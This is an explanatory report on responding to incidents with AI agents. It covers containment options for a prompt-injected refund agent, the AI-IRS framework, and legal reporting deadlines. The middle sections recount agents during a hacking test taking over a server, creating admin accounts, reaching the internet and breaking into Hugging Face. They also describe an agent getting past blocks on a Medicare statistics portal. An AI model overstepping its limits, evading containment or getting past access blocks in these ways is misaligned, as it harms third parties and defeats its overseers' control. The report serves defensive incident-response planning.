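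An hour is too long for the refund tool. If an attacker finds wording that works every time and sends it every seven seconds, the retailer pays out about $100,000 in that hour. The hour also starts when somebody declares an incident, not when the attack begins. A daily cap on refunds would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the attack until morning.

The retailer can choose among several actions. The times below are rough estimates for a small business that has prepared each one.

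| Action | Time | What it stops | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the refund tool | Under a minute | New refunds through the agent | Clerks handle refunds; data leaks continue |
| Revoke the payment key | Minutes | Anyone using that key, including from another machine | Breaks every program that shares the key |
| Filter inputs | Minutes to hours | Emails with known malicious wording | Blocks some customers; misses reworded attacks |
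| Roll back the standing instructions | Minutes | Effects of a bad recent change | Loses later fixes; useless if the old version has the same weakness |
| Roll back the model | Minutes to hours | A fault or backdoor found only in the new version | The old model may resist injection less well |
| Isolate the agent's server | Minutes | Everything that runs there | Stops customer support; copied keys still work |

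For a malicious email, switching off the refund tool is the best first step because it works however the email is worded and affects few honest customers. If refunds appear with no matching tool call, the retailer should first revoke the agent's payment key. The replacement must go on a clean machine, since an intruder still on the server could copy it again. Revoking the key is easier if the agent has its own, because revoking one shared with the website's checkout may stop the retailer from taking orders.

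The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) offers a way to see where such preparation is missing. Its concept, the AI Incident Response System or AI-IRS, rates a system on observability, meaning how well staff can follow its decisions and data, and controllability, meaning how precisely they can limit its behaviour. Applied to false refunds, the four combinations might look like this:

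| | Staff can control the refund tool | Staff cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see what the agent does** | They pause refunds and find the email | They watch false refunds go out |
| **Staff cannot see what it does** | They shut down far more than necessary | They learn of the theft from the bank |

The institute's warning about excessive shutdowns is useful, because a business that fears switching off its whole support desk may wait too long to switch off anything. But one rating for a whole system would hide differences between threats. The retailer can observe and control refunds but not customer data inside the tracking firm, so it should rate each threat separately. The document is a proposal with illustrative scenarios, so it provides no evidence that organisations using AI-IRS contain attacks faster.

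### Delays in detection in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. No outside attacker directed them. The incident left an unusually detailed record of how alerts led to decisions, and the sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents' activity; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
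| 5 July | After a server fails, responders find that agents have taken control of it, take it offline and revoke credentials |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert and investigates |
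| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The first useful alert came 14 days before the intrusion began. Responders traced the alert to agents using a server as a message board, but leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp how much that mattered. The failure was in the decision that followed the alert, not in the detection rule. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

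The containment of 5 July was also too narrow. Responders removed a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable routes they knew about, but within days the agents had exploited another flaw in the same software. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It still found and shut down another version of the model on 29 July, which shows how hard containment is without a complete inventory.

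OpenAI later ran its production review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the test covered only runs already known to be bad, so it didn't measure how many false alarms the system would raise on ordinary runs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits to a language model that sorts security alerts. The company says the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

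During the investigation, Hugging Face staff tried to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran an open model on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, which they say would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident.

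### Delays in telling the victim

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role the same day it discovered it, but was much slower to notify the Australian government in another case. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines got past blocks on an Australian Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company notified the government on 10 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

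Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents tabled in parliament showing that OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 of the 84 days to notice the incident, and at least 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributes the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A short warning that the facts were still uncertain would have let the government start its own checks in August.

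OpenAI sent the warning to a public mailbox, which caused further delay because staff checked it once a day and it often received hoaxes. The agency took another five days to inform the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, compares OpenAI's 84-day notification delay with delays of 72 days at Anthropic and about four months at Google. Parnes co-founded a security company and argues that victims need more protection. These cases also became public partly because they went badly, so they do not show how long notification usually takes.

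The retailer also depends on the tracking firm to warn it quickly, since only the firm may know that an intruder has changed its tool. Participants in NIST's workshop recommended contract terms that require suppliers to report incidents and preserve evidence, ExecutiveGov reports. The retailer should add a reporting deadline and a telephone number that is staffed at weekends.

### Legal reporting deadlines in the EU and the US

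CoSAI names the main reporting laws and advises companies to consult a lawyer, because the duties differ by place and industry. Their basic deadlines are:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in listed important sectors | Early warning of a significant incident in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
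| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| US: HIPAA | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | Notice to affected people within 60 days of discovering a breach |
| US: state breach laws | Businesses holding residents' personal data | Varies; 30 days to notify residents in New York and California |
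| US: CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours for a major incident, 24 hours after a ransom payment |

CIRCIA's duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect, so operators need to check the rule's status before relying on those figures. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. Businesses should plan for 72 hours unless that change becomes law.

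For the retailer, the type of loss matters more than the type of attack. A false refund costs money but does not by itself trigger the GDPR. An email that gets the agent to reveal another customer's address may trigger it if the retailer sells to people in the EU. Rules on personal data probably would not have applied to the Medicare case, because the agent reached statistics and file names.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when an organisation becomes aware of the breach. If a retailer never reads its logs and so doesn't notice a leak, the deadline doesn't start. The GDPR separately requires the retailer to protect personal data with appropriate security.
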